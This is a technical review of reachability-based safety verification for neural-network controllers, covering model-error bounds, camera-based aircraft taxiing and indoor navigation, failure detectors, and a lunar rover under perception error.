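Again the forward tube hit only the second obstacle, and only that obstacle's backward tube overlapped the initial states. Here this could not be guessed from the layout. Seen from above, the straight route passes the two cylinders' axes at almost the same distance, 1.05 and 1.12 units, and the policy can hit the slightly more distant cylinder. The computed set of safe initial states was smaller than the set found by sampling, so the computation was conservative.

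### How exact is the tube?

Gupta and Hwang compute the reachable tube on a grid, so their result has the numerical errors described in the previous section. A reader cannot estimate how large those errors are, because the paper reports no grid size, horizon or time step. Gupta and Hwang call the tube exact to contrast their algorithm with methods that approximate the tube by convex polyhedra, and the zero level of a function can indeed take non-convex shapes.

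I would worry more about the error box.

 

If the errors follow a normal distribution around zero, each has a magnitude above $3\sigma$ in 0.27 per cent of cases. For other distributions, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the share is at most 11 per cent. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation, however, is solved on the assumption that the bound holds at every state the trajectory visits.

A standard deviation is also unaffected by a constant error. With the scalar controller from the earlier sections, if the learned model underestimates the velocity by 0.05 everywhere, the errors are all equal, so their standard deviation is zero and the error box has no width. The computed tube begins at $0.703$, but the true one begins at $0.660$ on the right, so the method wrongly classifies the states in between as safe. Training would normally remove an error that is the same everywhere, but it may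 not remove one confined to a region with little data, such as the area around an obstacle that the robot has learned to avoid, which is where the backward tube starts.

Treating the error as an adversary is still sound, because a model's error is a fixed function of the state and action, so it can push the robot the same way step after step. If model 1's errors were independent noise, they would add up to a standard deviation of only 0.011 units in $x$ over 100 steps, compared with the 0.34 that the adversary can achieve.

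The result is therefore conditional on the box. *Safety Verification of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, Gupta's master's thesis on the same framework, includes this condition when it describes the result as a yes-or-no answer in the presence of some bounded noise.

A later experiment suggests how many standard deviations may be needed to cover a whole region. In *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) model unknown dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a standard deviation at every state and control. In a test with two state variables and 100 observations, covering the true velocity at every grid point took 5.3 standard deviations for 99 per cent probability and 4.3 for 50 per cent. The comparison with Gupta and Hwang's box is loose, because these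 standard deviations vary from state to state and the bound covers all controls, but three would have been too few in that test.

### Later bounds on model error

Some recent work still leaves the user to bound the model's error. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, compute sound forward sets for control loops in which both the model and the controller are networks, but they assume the radius of the uncertainty. The method in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) learns a neural model of the closed loop from samples before verification. A certificate for such a model applies to the real system only if the user also bounds the model's error.

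If the true dynamics are known, a verifier can prove such a bound. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, replace complicated known dynamics with a simpler network and treat the difference, which they prove is at most $\varepsilon$, as a disturbance. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, speed up the proof by dividing the region into boxes and bounding the dynamics by linear functions on each. They certified a network for a spacecraft model with seven inputs in 95 seconds. They also note that $\varepsilon$ can differ from box to box. In the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, this would only require making $\bar d_i$ a function of the state.

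In one test, a network that predicts whole trajectories had a mean squared error of 0.002 on validation data, so its typical error was about 0.045. The verifier certified an error of at most 0.1 on 99 per cent of the region, but found two starting states near a corner where the error was larger. A $3\sigma$ box, which allows errors up to about 0.13, might have covered them, but the validation data alone could not have established that.

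Gupta and Hwang's robots are meant to have unknown dynamics, and then a proof needs some other assumption. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) uses a Lipschitz constant $L_e$ of the model's error. If every state in a region lies within a distance $b$ of a data point, and the error at the data points is at most $e$, the error anywhere in the region is at most

$$e+L_e\,b.$$

For the ground robot, 1,000 evenly spaced test points would cover the rectangle around the start and goal with $b\approx0.14$. The second term would then stay below model 3's allowed error of 0.0009 in $x$ only if the error changed by at most about 0.0065 per unit of distance. The error may well change this slowly for such a simple robot, but a standard deviation cannot show that it does.

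One can also do without the learned model. Choi and colleagues bound the Hamiltonian directly from recorded velocities and a known Lipschitz constant. They optimize over the control, but their argument also works for a fixed policy. If the closed loop has Lipschitz constant $L$ and moved at velocity $v_i$ in state $x_i$, then

$$H_\pi(x,p)\ \ge\ \max_i\big\{p\cdot v_i-L\,|x-x_i|\,|p|\big\}.$$

Every record gives a valid lower bound, and the maximum of these bounds is the tightest. The resulting tube is conservative, as with the boxes of commands in the previous section.

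As Oh and colleagues point out, a valid $L$ is hard to certify from finite data. Their Gaussian process replaces $L$ with a prior assumption about the dynamics, and the computed safe set then lies inside the true one with a chosen probability. With that probability set to 99 per cent, the computed set recovered 55 per cent of the true safe set in their test when the guarantee covered the continuous region, and 71 per cent when it covered only the grid points. Liu, Cho and Choi (2026), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty*, obtain a similar guarantee from a few short, noisy trajectories, for dynamics that are a weighted sum of known functions with unknown weights. They demonstrate it on a lunar lander with six state variables.

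Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, come closest to Gupta and Hwang's setting, with a learned neural model and a neural policy. They replace the $3\sigma$ rule with *conformal prediction*, which uses a high quantile of the errors on fresh trajectories as the bound. This requires future trajectories to come from the same source as the fresh ones, but makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. They then compute forward sets in discrete time from 2,000 sampled starting states and count how many stay safe.

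With their settings, the guaranteed probability of safety is at most 83 per cent, even if all 2,000 pass. Their theorem also assumes that the error bound holds with 90 per cent probability from each starting state, but conformal prediction ensures this only on average over starting states. Subtracting the 10 per cent failure rate instead of multiplying by 0.9 avoids that assumption and lowers the guaranteed probability by only 0.3 percentage points.

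This guarantee applies to a randomly drawn start and does not identify which starts are safe. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) similarly notes that conformal sets contain a future sample with the stated probability but can differ greatly from the full reachable set. A small group of unsafe initial states can fall within the permitted failure rate, whereas a backward tube would identify them.

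## Aircraft taxiing and indoor navigation from camera images

Gupta and Hwang's policies read the robot's state directly. Chakraborty and Bansal analyze two controllers that steer from camera images instead.

### One image for each state

Three functions in sequence produce the taxiing Cessna's command. The flight simulator X-Plane renders the image $S(x,E)$ that a camera on the right wing would record in state $x$, where $E$ stands for the surroundings: the runway, the time of day and the weather. A convolutional network $C$, which applies the same small filters all over the image, estimates the aircraft's offset and heading. A steering law $P$ converts the estimates into a turn rate. Together they form the policy

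$$\hat\pi(x)=P(C(S(x,E))).$$

With fixed surroundings and no disturbance, the equation is pure advection.

In fixed surroundings, each aircraft state produces only one camera image, so the images the aircraft can encounter form a three-dimensional family. The solver therefore needs only one image per grid point, about a million in all. The images that lead to failure are those the camera records from states inside the backward reachable tube. Searching for them directly would be impractical, because each image has 360 × 200 pixels with three colour values, or 216,000 numbers, and almost no combination of those numbers looks like a runway. Because the analysis covers only images that the camera would record from some state, it does not cover images that an attacker has altered.

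### Failures on the runway

The aircraft fails when it is 10 metres or more from the centreline. To measure how many failures are due to vision, Chakraborty and Bansal also computed an ideal tube, using the same steering law with exact values of the offset and heading. Only the estimates differ between the two tubes, so the network's errors account for every state in the actual tube but not in the ideal one.

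Many of these extra states have the aircraft near either runway edge and pointing outward, where the camera image shows little of the runway. At a position 160 metres along the runway, the network's estimation errors are unusually large in the same states.

The ideal tube is symmetric about the centreline, but the actual tube is larger on the right. The camera is on the right wing, so it has a wider view of the runway when the aircraft is on the left.

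At 110 metres along the runway, the tube is unusually large on the right-hand side. Chakraborty and Bansal simulated a run from a state in this region and inspected the images. The network had treated a painted side marking as the centreline, and the aircraft followed the marking off the runway. When they covered the marking in the images with a patch of the runway's colour and repeated the run, the aircraft completed its task. Nothing else had changed, so this is good evidence that the marking caused that failure. They describe this test for only one starting state, so it does not prove that the marking explains the whole enlarged region.

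An earlier paper on the same runway, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021), proves that the aircraft stays on the runway from any offset if its heading error is reasonably small. This does not necessarily contradict the findings above, because the proof replaces the camera with a trained image generator and covers only images that this generator can produce. The generator's training images came from a 200-metre stretch that begins about 300 metres down the runway, whereas Chakraborty and Bansal analyzed positions from 100 to 250 metres. If both distances are measured from the same end, the training images did not include the stretch with the misleading marking.

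### Day and night

Chakraborty and Bansal repeated the analysis for 9 pm. At 110 metres, the night tube is smaller than the morning tube on the right, because the side marking is too dark to mislead the network. To check this explanation, they varied only the brightness of the marking in the night image from one state. The error in the estimated offset fell as the marking became darker.

At 190 metres, the night tube is larger than the morning tube near the left edge, where the centreline is hard to see at night. From one starting state, the aircraft leaves the runway at night but not in the morning. Neither time of day is safer everywhere, so a starting state is safe at both times only if it lies outside both tubes.

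### The indoor robot

The other case is a wheeled robot that drives to a goal through an office it has no map of. Its five state variables are two position coordinates, heading, forward speed and turn rate, and it controls its forward and angular acceleration. The network receives a camera image, the robot's forward speed and turn rate, and the goal's position. It outputs a waypoint, which is a nearby position to head for, and a planner computes a smooth path to it. A simulator renders the images from a dataset of Stanford buildings.

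Because the robot also has to arrive, Chakraborty and Bansal compute a *reach-avoid tube*, which contains the states from which it reaches the goal without a collision. Let $m(x)$ be $0.3$ metres minus the distance to the goal, so that $m$ is positive inside the goal area. The value of a starting state is

$$B(x,t)=\max_{\tau\in[t,T]}\ \min\Big\{m(\xi(\tau)),\ \min_{s\in[t,\tau]} l(\xi(s))\Big\}.$$

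It is positive exactly when the robot enters the goal area at some time $\tau$ and has hit nothing until then. In the standard form of the corresponding equation, with the closed-loop velocity $g$,

$$\min\big\{\,l-B,\ \max\{\,m-B,\ B_t+\nabla B\cdot g\,\}\big\}=0,\qquad B(x,T)=\min\{l(x),m(x)\}.$$

The maximum over $\tau$ is taken only over times on a trajectory that the policy has already determined, so there is still no control to optimize.

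Chakraborty and Bansal treat every state outside the reach-avoid tube as unsafe, which is slightly too broad because the tube also excludes states from which the robot hits nothing but runs out of time. They do not compute an ideal tube for comparison because they argue that a perfect controller could reach the goal from every obstacle-free state. This ignores braking distance. A robot moving at $0.3$ metres per second that can brake at $0.5$ metres per second squared needs 9 centimetres to stop, so some states directly in front of an obstacle lead to a collision under any controller.

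Their simulations from selected states outside the tube show several kinds of collision:

- **Furniture at close range.** The robot clips a table corner or runs into chair legs, because the waypoint leads around the obstacle too tightly. When it started further from the chairs, with a less obstructed view, it reached the goal.
- **Narrow gaps.** The robot's base has a radius of 0.2 metres, but the network places waypoints in gaps too narrow for it, such as one between a chair and a table. The robot also fails in some gaps that are wide enough. Chakraborty and Bansal suggest adding a depth estimate to the network's input.
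- **A particular wall.** The waypoint lies inside the wall. After they recoloured the wall in the image to match a different one, the waypoint moved to the floor.
- **A glass door.** The floor is visible through the glass, and the robot drives into it.

The recolouring test resembles the masking test on the runway. It shows that the wall's colour affects the waypoint, but it doesn't show which other colours would cause the same error.

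### Where the time goes

| | Taxiing aircraft | Indoor robot |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 101 × 101 × 101 | 51 × 51 × 21 × 21 × 21 |
| Grid points | 1.03 million | 24.1 million |
| Time for the reachability analysis | 6.5 hours | 6.5 days |
| Average time per simulated run | 6 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Estimated time to simulate from every starting state | 67.5 days | about 11,000 days |
| Simulation time divided by analysis time | about 250 | about 1,700 |

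The estimate for the aircraft is inconsistent. Chakraborty and Bansal write that they needed about $10^5$ starting states, but at 6 seconds per run, the estimated 67.5 days is enough for 972,000 runs. That is close to the number of grid points, so the $10^5$ is probably a slip. With only $10^5$ runs, simulation would take about 7 days, still some 25 times as long as the reachability analysis. The estimate for the robot is consistent with its grid, but the 40 seconds per run is an average of only ten runs.

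The table confirms that most of the saving comes from reusing images. The aircraft analysis took about 23 milliseconds per grid point, nearly all of it spent rendering the image and running the network. At that rate, a 6-second simulation can process about 260 images, which is close to the ratio of 250 in the table. For the robot, the same calculation gives about 1,900 images per run, compared with a ratio of 1,700.

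A simulator that interpolates between the stored commands saves just as much. It needs about 165 million interpolations to simulate 8 seconds from every grid point in steps of 0.05 seconds, which takes less than three minutes at a million interpolations per second. Lin and colleagues solved the equation in 2 seconds, but both times are negligible compared with the hours spent on images. So without a disturbance, solving the equation has no important speed advantage over interpolated simulation.

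Random search also looks better when measured in time. The 145 runs it needed on average to find the runway-marking failure take about 15 minutes, while the analysis takes 6.5 hours, so an engineer who only wants an example will get one much sooner from random search. The tube's advantage is that it shows how far each group of failures extends and how it changes along the runway.

### What the tubes leave out

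Each tube applies to one set of surroundings. The day and night results show that changing the lighting can remove failures in one place and create them in another. Different weather, fresh paint or a parked vehicle would each require new images and a new tube.

As with the tent in the scalar example, the stored commands also miss any marking that misleads the network only between two grid points. Along the runway, the aircraft covers the distance between points in 0.3 seconds, so a wrong turn command of 0.2 radians per second would change its heading by about 3 degrees. The robot's grid is much coarser. If its 21 headings span the full circle, they are roughly 18 degrees apart, and the camera's view can change a lot over that angle. Chakraborty and Bansal confirm individual failures with simulations that render every image, but they do not report how often such simulations agree with the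 tube overall.

The tubes also assume that the controller reacts continuously, but the robot's navigation system, which comes from *Combining Optimal Control and Learning for Visual Navigation in Novel Environments* (2019), computes a new waypoint only at intervals. *Generating Robust Supervision for Learning-Based Visual Navigation Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2019) uses a version in which the robot tracks each planned path for a fixed number of seconds before it uses a new image. During that time, its command depends on the old plan as well as the current state. The tubes describe a robot that replans at every instant, which could let it correct some errors sooner than the real system.

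### A failure detector trained on the tubes

Computing a tube requires a simulator and hours of rendering, so an aircraft cannot do it while taxiing on an unfamiliar runway. In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023) use tubes to train a network that recognizes dangerous images. They computed 12 tubes on grids, one for each combination of three runways, two times of day and two cloud conditions. For each combination, they then rendered 20,000 images from random states and labelled an image "failure" if its state was inside the tube. This gave 240,000 labelled images without manual work.

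The labels differ from those based on the size of the vision network's error, because the aircraft recovers from large errors in some states, while small errors in others eventually take it off the runway. Disagreement among five separately trained vision networks was not a reliable warning either, because in some states all five gave similar wrong estimates.

In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) replace the grids with DeepReach. For each of five runways, they train one network to give the value for any state at three times of day and in two cloud conditions. Cloud cover made little difference to the tubes, probably because the vision system averages neighbouring pixels before processing an image.

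The neural method took about 15 hours, including 2 hours of training, compared with about 19 hours for a grid. Time of day and cloud cover stay constant during a run, so the equation has no derivatives with respect to either. A grid solver can therefore treat their six combinations as six separate problems with three state variables each, although Chakraborty and colleagues describe the grid problem as five-dimensional. In this example, the extra conditions multiply the number of images but do not make the equation harder to solve.

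The new detector has a guarantee on its *recall*, the share of failure images it flags. It scores each image from 0 (safe) to 1 (failure). Chakraborty and colleagues used conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold so that 99.5 per cent of failure images should score above it. The resulting threshold is only 0.019, so the detector raises an alarm unless an image's score is very close to 0.

The detector was trained on morning and night images from three runways, then tested on evening images from these runways and two new ones. Replacing a threshold of 0.5 with the calibrated threshold raised average recall from 98.0 to 99.2 per cent but lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 89.8 per cent. Recall stayed slightly below the target because the guarantee requires test images to come from the same conditions as the calibration images, which these did not. On the San Francisco runway, one of the two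 new ones, recall was 99.9 per cent, but many false alarms reduced accuracy to about 71 per cent.

The guarantee also depends on the labels being correct. If the computed tube misses a group of failures, their images are labeled safe in both training and calibration, so the measured recall leaves them out. Most of the detector's errors occur near the edge of the tube, where safe and unsafe states produce almost identical images. The detector also missed failures caused by yellow lines, which were absent from the runways used in training.

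### Slowing down, switching sensors and retraining

Both papers test a simple response to an alarm, in which the aircraft slows by 0.01 metres per second for each flagged image. In one test case on the original runway, Gupta and colleagues found that this shrank the tube from 25.75 to 18.24 per cent of the state space. Chakraborty and colleagues report a reduction from 25.75 to 14.83 per cent with the newer detector.

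Part of this improvement may come from the model. The system processes 25 images per second with the detector running, so continuous alarms slow the aircraft at 0.25 metres per second squared. From 5 metres per second, it would need 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop. Within the later study's 10-second horizon, it would still travel 37.5 metres, compared with 50 metres without braking. Some states may therefore drop out of the tube only because the horizon ends before the aircraft reaches the runway's edge.

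The model also lets the aircraft turn at the same rate however slowly it moves, so braking tightens its turns. In the model that Katz and colleagues use, the turn rate for a given steering angle is proportional to speed. In that model, braking would not change the path for a given sequence of steering angles, and the aircraft would have to stop before the edge to avoid failure.

Another response to an alarm is to switch from the camera to GPS. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated this by adding random noise to the true offset and heading, with standard deviations of one metre and one degree respectively. The tube shrank considerably. Independent errors largely cancel over many readings, but a real GPS error can persist and push the aircraft steadily to one side.

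Retraining the vision network with images of its failures reduced the volume of the tube by 20 per cent. On a different runway, in Atlanta, the average estimation error fell by 10 per cent over 125 runs, but the retrained network was worse than the original in some states. It also failed where another runway merged from the right, a feature missing from the added images. The tube therefore has to be computed again for each retrained network.

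### Lighting as an input

Later work on image generators offers a way to cover a range of lighting conditions at once. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, train a generator $G(x,z)$ that produces an image from the state $x$ and a few physical quantities $z$, such as the lighting. On the taxiing task, a generator with 50,000 parameters reproduced unseen images more accurately than an older one with 2.76 million. They verify a different system, an emergency brake, by propagating bounds. The same kind of generator would also fit into the Hamiltonian:

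$$H(x,p)=\min_{z}\ p\cdot f\big(x,\,P(C(G(x,z)))\big).$$

The minimum selects the most dangerous lighting at each moment. This is more cautious than combining the tubes for each fixed condition, because the adversary may change the lighting during a run. If the solver finds the exact minimum or a lower bound, one calculation covers the whole permitted range of lighting.

The result would still apply only to the generator's images, and Akinwande and colleagues have no proof that those images match the camera's. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) has the same limitation, and its generator produces only one image per state, so it cannot represent changes in lighting.

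## Taxiing aircraft and lunar rover under bounded perception error

Computing a tube from camera images requires an image, real or generated, for every state. RoVer-CoRe, a framework by Lin and colleagues, requires only a bound on the error in the state estimate. It appeared in November 2025, and a longer version followed in 2026.

In the general form of the loop, a camera turns the state into an observation, an estimator turns the observation and an error $e$ into an estimate, and the policy acts on the estimate. Lin and colleagues replace the first two steps with the estimate $\hat x=x+e$ introduced earlier, where each component $e_i$ lies between $-\bar e_i$ and $\bar e_i$. They argue that this loses no generality, because one can always choose bounds wide enough to contain every error.

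Bounding the perception error loses the link between state and image. In Chakraborty and Bansal's analysis, each state has one image and therefore one error, whereas here an adversary may apply the largest permitted error in any state and change it at any moment. If the bounds hold for every image, the resulting tube contains the tube of the actual vision network.

### Perception error in the Hamiltonian

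The Hamiltonian is the joint minimum over error and disturbance described earlier:

$$H(x,\nabla V)=\min_{e}\min_{d}\ \nabla V\cdot f(x,\pi(x+e),d).$$

In the scalar system $\dot x=x+\pi(x+e)$, the network can weaken or strengthen the effect of an error. With the original two-neuron network and errors of up to $0.2$, the two-second tube still begins at $0.703$, because beyond that point the estimate never falls below $0.503$, where the network's output is still at its limit of $-0.5$. A disturbance of the same size acting directly on the velocity moved the edge to $0.530$.

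This example adds the narrow tent between $0.7$ and $0.8$ from the section on grids to the network. At $x=0.9$, the adversary can place the estimate anywhere from $0.7$ to $1.1$. The worst choice is $e=-0.15$, which puts the estimate at the tip of the tent, where the control is $0$ instead of $-0.5$. A gradient search that starts at $e=0$ stops immediately because the function is flat there, so it overestimates the Hamiltonian and can leave unsafe states out of the tube. With the true minimum, the tube begins at $0.502$, compared with $0.669$ for the same network without perception error. The adversary can hold the estimate at $0.75$ while the true state moves from $0.55$ to $0.95$.

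### Exact minimization for the taxiing aircraft

For the aircraft, the minimum has a formula. The steering law is $\tan(-0.013\,\hat p-0.44\,\hat\theta)$, and the tangent increases with its argument over the relevant range. The adversary therefore shifts the argument as far as possible in whichever direction lowers $V$:

$$\min_e V_\theta\,u=V_\theta\tan\!\big(-0.013\,p-0.44\,\theta-\mathrm{sgn}(V_\theta)\,s\big),\qquad s=0.013\,\bar e_p+0.44\,\bar e_\theta.$$

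(Lin and colleagues print a sine where the formula needs the sign function, evidently a misprint.) Only the combined shift $s$ matters, so one degree of heading error is as harmful as 0.59 metres of offset error.

In a rough linear approximation, an aircraft under a constant perception error settles at an offset of $-e_p-(0.44/0.013)\,e_\theta$. An aircraft that starts on the centreline therefore leaves the runway when the offset error in metres plus 0.59 times the heading error in degrees reaches about 10. Errors of 4 metres and 10 degrees together are about enough. Varying the error doesn't help the adversary within the 20-second horizon, because the aircraft responds too slowly.

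Lin and colleagues take their bounds from the vision network's errors on a test set of simulated runway images. For each *coverage* $c$, they choose bounds that contain a fraction $c$ of the observed errors, then compute a tube on the $101^3$ grid described earlier, which takes at most 2 seconds. The tube grows with $c$. The task's starting state, on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, stays outside the tube up to a coverage of 0.9968.

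That leaves 0.32 per cent of the test errors outside the bounds. At 25 images per second, a 20-second run contains 500 images. If their errors were independent and followed the test distribution, an average of 1.6 per run would exceed the bounds, and four runs in five would contain at least one. A single error outside the bounds does not necessarily matter, because the resulting command lasts only 0.04 seconds and the analysis already assumes the worst permitted error for the whole run.

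Consecutive images are not independent, however. The aircraft that followed the painted side marking off the runway received misleading images one after another. Even if only a small share of the test images produce large errors, those errors can occur in a long sequence. Coverage of a test set also does not bound the errors on images outside it, such as those taken in other weather or on another runway. Even at a coverage of 1, the guarantee would extend only to errors no larger than the largest one in the test set.

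### Choosing steering gains

The tube is quick to compute, so Lin and colleagues repeat the calculation for many pairs of steering gains. At a coverage of 0.997, the original pair fails from the starting state, but some other pairs remain safe. They also examine two other unsafe pairs. One has a high offset gain, which makes the aircraft over-correct when its position estimate is wrong. The other has a high heading gain, and the aircraft can drift off the runway while the estimate shows it aligned with the centreline.

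The linear approximation explains both. If the steering law is $\tan(a\hat p+b\hat\theta)$, a constant heading error $e_\theta$ displaces the aircraft by $(b/a)\,e_\theta$. Increasing the magnitude of $b$ therefore increases the displacement, while increasing the magnitude of $a$ reduces both the displacement and the damping. Doubling $a$ from $-0.013$ to $-0.026$ halves the displacement but lowers the damping ratio from 0.86 to 0.61. With the doubled $a$, an error that reverses at the right moment can push the aircraft 18 per cent past the offset at which it would settle under a constant error.

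Gains chosen this way are safe only under the assumed error bounds. They also change which states the aircraft visits, and therefore which images the camera records, so an engineer should measure the vision errors again with the new gains.

### Replacing the network by a box of commands

A large network rarely allows an exact minimum. Lin and colleagues instead use the bound-propagation program α,β-CROWN to compute, for each state $x$, a box $U(x)$ that contains every command $\pi(x+e)$ the permitted errors can cause. As with the boxes over grid cells, minimizing over $U(x)$ gives a lower bound on the Hamiltonian:

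$$\underline H(x,\nabla V)=\min_{u\in U(x)}\min_d\ \nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d)\ \le\ H(x,\nabla V).$$

For a system with one control that enters the dynamics linearly, such as the rover below, the box itself adds no conservatism. The network is continuous, so its possible outputs fill an interval, and a linear expression is smallest at one end of it. Any conservatism comes from bounds that are wider than this interval. With several controls, the box also contains combinations that the network never produces. Lin and colleagues suggest a convex hull for such cases.

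A lower Hamiltonian is safe to use because of the comparison principle, which earlier sections used without proof. The proof is short when the value functions are smooth and the largest difference between them occurs at some state. Let $\underline V$ and $V$ solve the variational inequality with $\underline H$ and $H$, and suppose that $\underline V$ exceeded $V$ somewhere. Choose $\eta>0$ small enough that

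$$D=\underline V-V-\eta\,(T-t)$$

is still positive somewhere. At the final time both value functions equal $l$, so $D=0$ there, and $D$ must reach its maximum earlier. At that maximum the gradients of $\underline V$ and $V$ agree, and $\underline V_t\le V_t-\eta$. Also $V<\underline V\le l$, so the obstacle branch $l-V$ is positive and the other branch must vanish: $V_t+H=0$. Therefore

$$\underline V_t+\underline H\ \le\ V_t-\eta+H\ =\ -\eta\ <\ 0.$$

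But $\underline V_t+\underline H\ge 0$ by the variational inequality for $\underline V$. Hence $\underline V\le V$ everywhere, and the computed tube contains the true one.

Value functions with kinks require a longer proof, which compares $\underline V$ at one state with $V$ at a nearby state and needs a bound on how much the Hamiltonian changes between them. Liu and colleagues prove a version of the principle for this type of variational inequality. Oh and colleagues assume the principle, and require the two solutions to agree at the edges of the region as well as at the final time. A solver that extrapolates past the edge of its grid does not ensure that they agree at the edges.

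Lin and colleagues cite Choi and colleagues for this step, who prove the inequality using a game. In the case of the box, every sequence of errors produces commands inside $U(x)$, so an adversary who picks commands from the box can do anything that an adversary who picks errors can. The worst outcome the first adversary can force is therefore no higher than the worst the second can force.

### A rover in the dark

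The second case is inspired by NASA's *Endurance* concept for a rover that explores the Moon during the lunar night. The rover drives at 1 metre per second and steers around circular obstacles towards a goal. It estimates its position from camera images, less accurately in the dark. Headlights remove the error but use a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues assume that $t'$ seconds after the lights go out, the error is at most $0.1t'$ metres in each position coordinate and $0.02t'$ radians in heading. After 5 seconds, these bounds are half a metre and almost 6 degrees.

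The analysis covers two controllers. One is a model predictive controller (MPC), which repeatedly optimizes the path a short way ahead. Its commands are available as a table, so a program can enumerate every command within the error range and find the exact minimum. The other is a neural network trained to imitate the MPC.

Because the error depends on time, α,β-CROWN must bound the network separately at each time point. The grid has 100 points for each of the three state variables and 100 points in time, for a total of 100 million. Bounding the network at all of them takes about 30 minutes, at more than 50,000 boxes per second, whereas solving the equation takes about 20 seconds. Time adds no dimension to the value function, which still has a million entries at any one moment.

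The network's tubes are larger than the planner's at every horizon. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the network's imperfect imitation of the planner and to loose bounds on the network's output. The remedy for the first is more training and for the second more verification time, but the comparison does not separate their effects. One could estimate the share of each by sampling the network's outputs within each error range and solving the equation with the sampled extremes. The resulting tube would not be sound, but the gap between it and the tube from α,β-CROWN would show roughly how much of the difference comes from loose bounds.

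The earlier test, in which 10,000 random runs from every grid state missed many unsafe states, used the planner. The runs missed these states because independent random errors largely cancel, as in the scalar example. Excess caution in the reachability calculation does not explain the difference, since the planner's Hamiltonian is exact and several of the missed states come with an explicit sequence of errors that leads to a collision. The random estimates had settled after about a tenth of the runs, so stopping when the results no longer changed would have given the wrong tube.

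Errors in the dark are unlikely to be independent, though. A position estimate built up from successive images drifts, so an error to one side tends to persist. The adversary is more realistic than the random test in this respect, but it is also too strong, because it can move the estimate instantly from half a metre left to half a metre right, which drift cannot do. Limiting the speed of the drift would require adding the three errors to the state, making it six-dimensional, which is too many dimensions for a grid this fine.

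### When to switch on the lights

Lin and colleagues use the analysis to decide how long the rover can leave its headlights off. They first compute the tube with no perception error. Outside this tube, the rover avoids a collision if it keeps the lights on. They then use the tube as the failure set of a second calculation, in which the error grows in the dark. The rover can leave the lights off until the earliest time at which it could enter the tube.

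The rover can look this time up before it turns its lights off, while its estimate is still exact, and then needs only a clock to know when to turn them back on. In simulations from the starting states that had led to collisions in the dark, this rule kept the rover safe with both controllers. The lights came on slightly earlier with the network, whose tube is larger. Lin and colleagues report long dark periods but don't give a figure for the energy saved.

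The rule assumes that the lights remove the error completely. If a few centimetres of error remained, the first tube would have to include them, and the rover could not rely on an exact state when it set the clock. The first tube also has to cover the whole remaining drive, because a state outside a tube that covers only the next 5 seconds may still lead to a collision in the sixth second.

### What "sound" covers

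Lin and colleagues call the analysis with the box of commands conservative but sound. The comparison argument justifies this for the exact solution of the equation. But they compute the solution on a grid with hj_reachability, so the numerical errors described earlier remain, and some of them shrink the tube.

Oh and colleagues' weaker guarantee covers only the solver's grid points. It ensures, with a chosen probability, that the value computed from the bounded Hamiltonian is no higher than the value *the same solver* would compute from the true Hamiltonian. If the solver overestimates the value, a state can satisfy this guarantee and still be unsafe.

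The network bounds also apply only at grid points, and just after the lights go out the assumed perception error is too small to cover the states in between. Half a grid cell is about $0.03$ radians in heading, and the assumed error takes a second and a half of darkness to grow that large. The earlier remedy of bounding the policy over whole cells is unusually simple here because an engineer can widen the input range given to α,β-CROWN by half a cell on each side without making more calls to the verifier.

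### A test against a set-propagation tool

The 2026 version adds a comparison with NNV 2.0, a toolbox that propagates sets through the network and the dynamics. Both methods analyze the same ReLU network, with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, in a simplified rover task with one obstacle of radius 1 metre. The perception error is at most 0.5 metres in each coordinate and 0.1 radians in heading. NNV computes sets forward in time, so Lin and colleagues start from the obstacle and run the dynamics in reverse.

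The table gives the tube volumes in square metres times radians. Both volumes include the obstacle, which accounts for $\pi\cdot2\pi\approx19.7$ of these units, and the last column excludes it.

| Horizon | RoVer-CoRe | NNV 2.0 | Ratio | Ratio without the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 | 4.1 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 | 3.7 |
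| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 | 3.8 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 | 3.6 |

The ratio in the fourth column grows mainly because the obstacle makes up less and less of each tube. Lin and colleagues interpret the growth as evidence that NNV's errors compound from step to step, but the last column does not support this. NNV adds about four times as many states as RoVer-CoRe within the first half second, and the factor then stays about the same.

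The difference in size is still large, and a more precise NNV setting only reduced the ratio at 1 second to 2.04. But the methods differ in both how they bound the network and how they propagate the motion, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either. RoVer-CoRe's smaller volumes also don't account for grid error. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, and RoVer-CoRe took about 27 seconds on one graphics processor, including 17 seconds for the network bounds. These times are hard to compare because the hardware differs.

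### Perception error at run time

Two later papers let the controller respond to the uncertainty. Rober, Rose and How (2026) object in *GUARDIAN* that RoVer-CoRe's single closed-loop function is hard to obtain for complicated control systems. They also want protection against an attacker who alters the camera image during operation. At each step, their method uses a network verifier to bound the estimates that the unaltered image could have produced, and adds a margin for the estimator's ordinary error. A safety filter then overrides the controller's command if it would be unsafe for any state in the resulting range.

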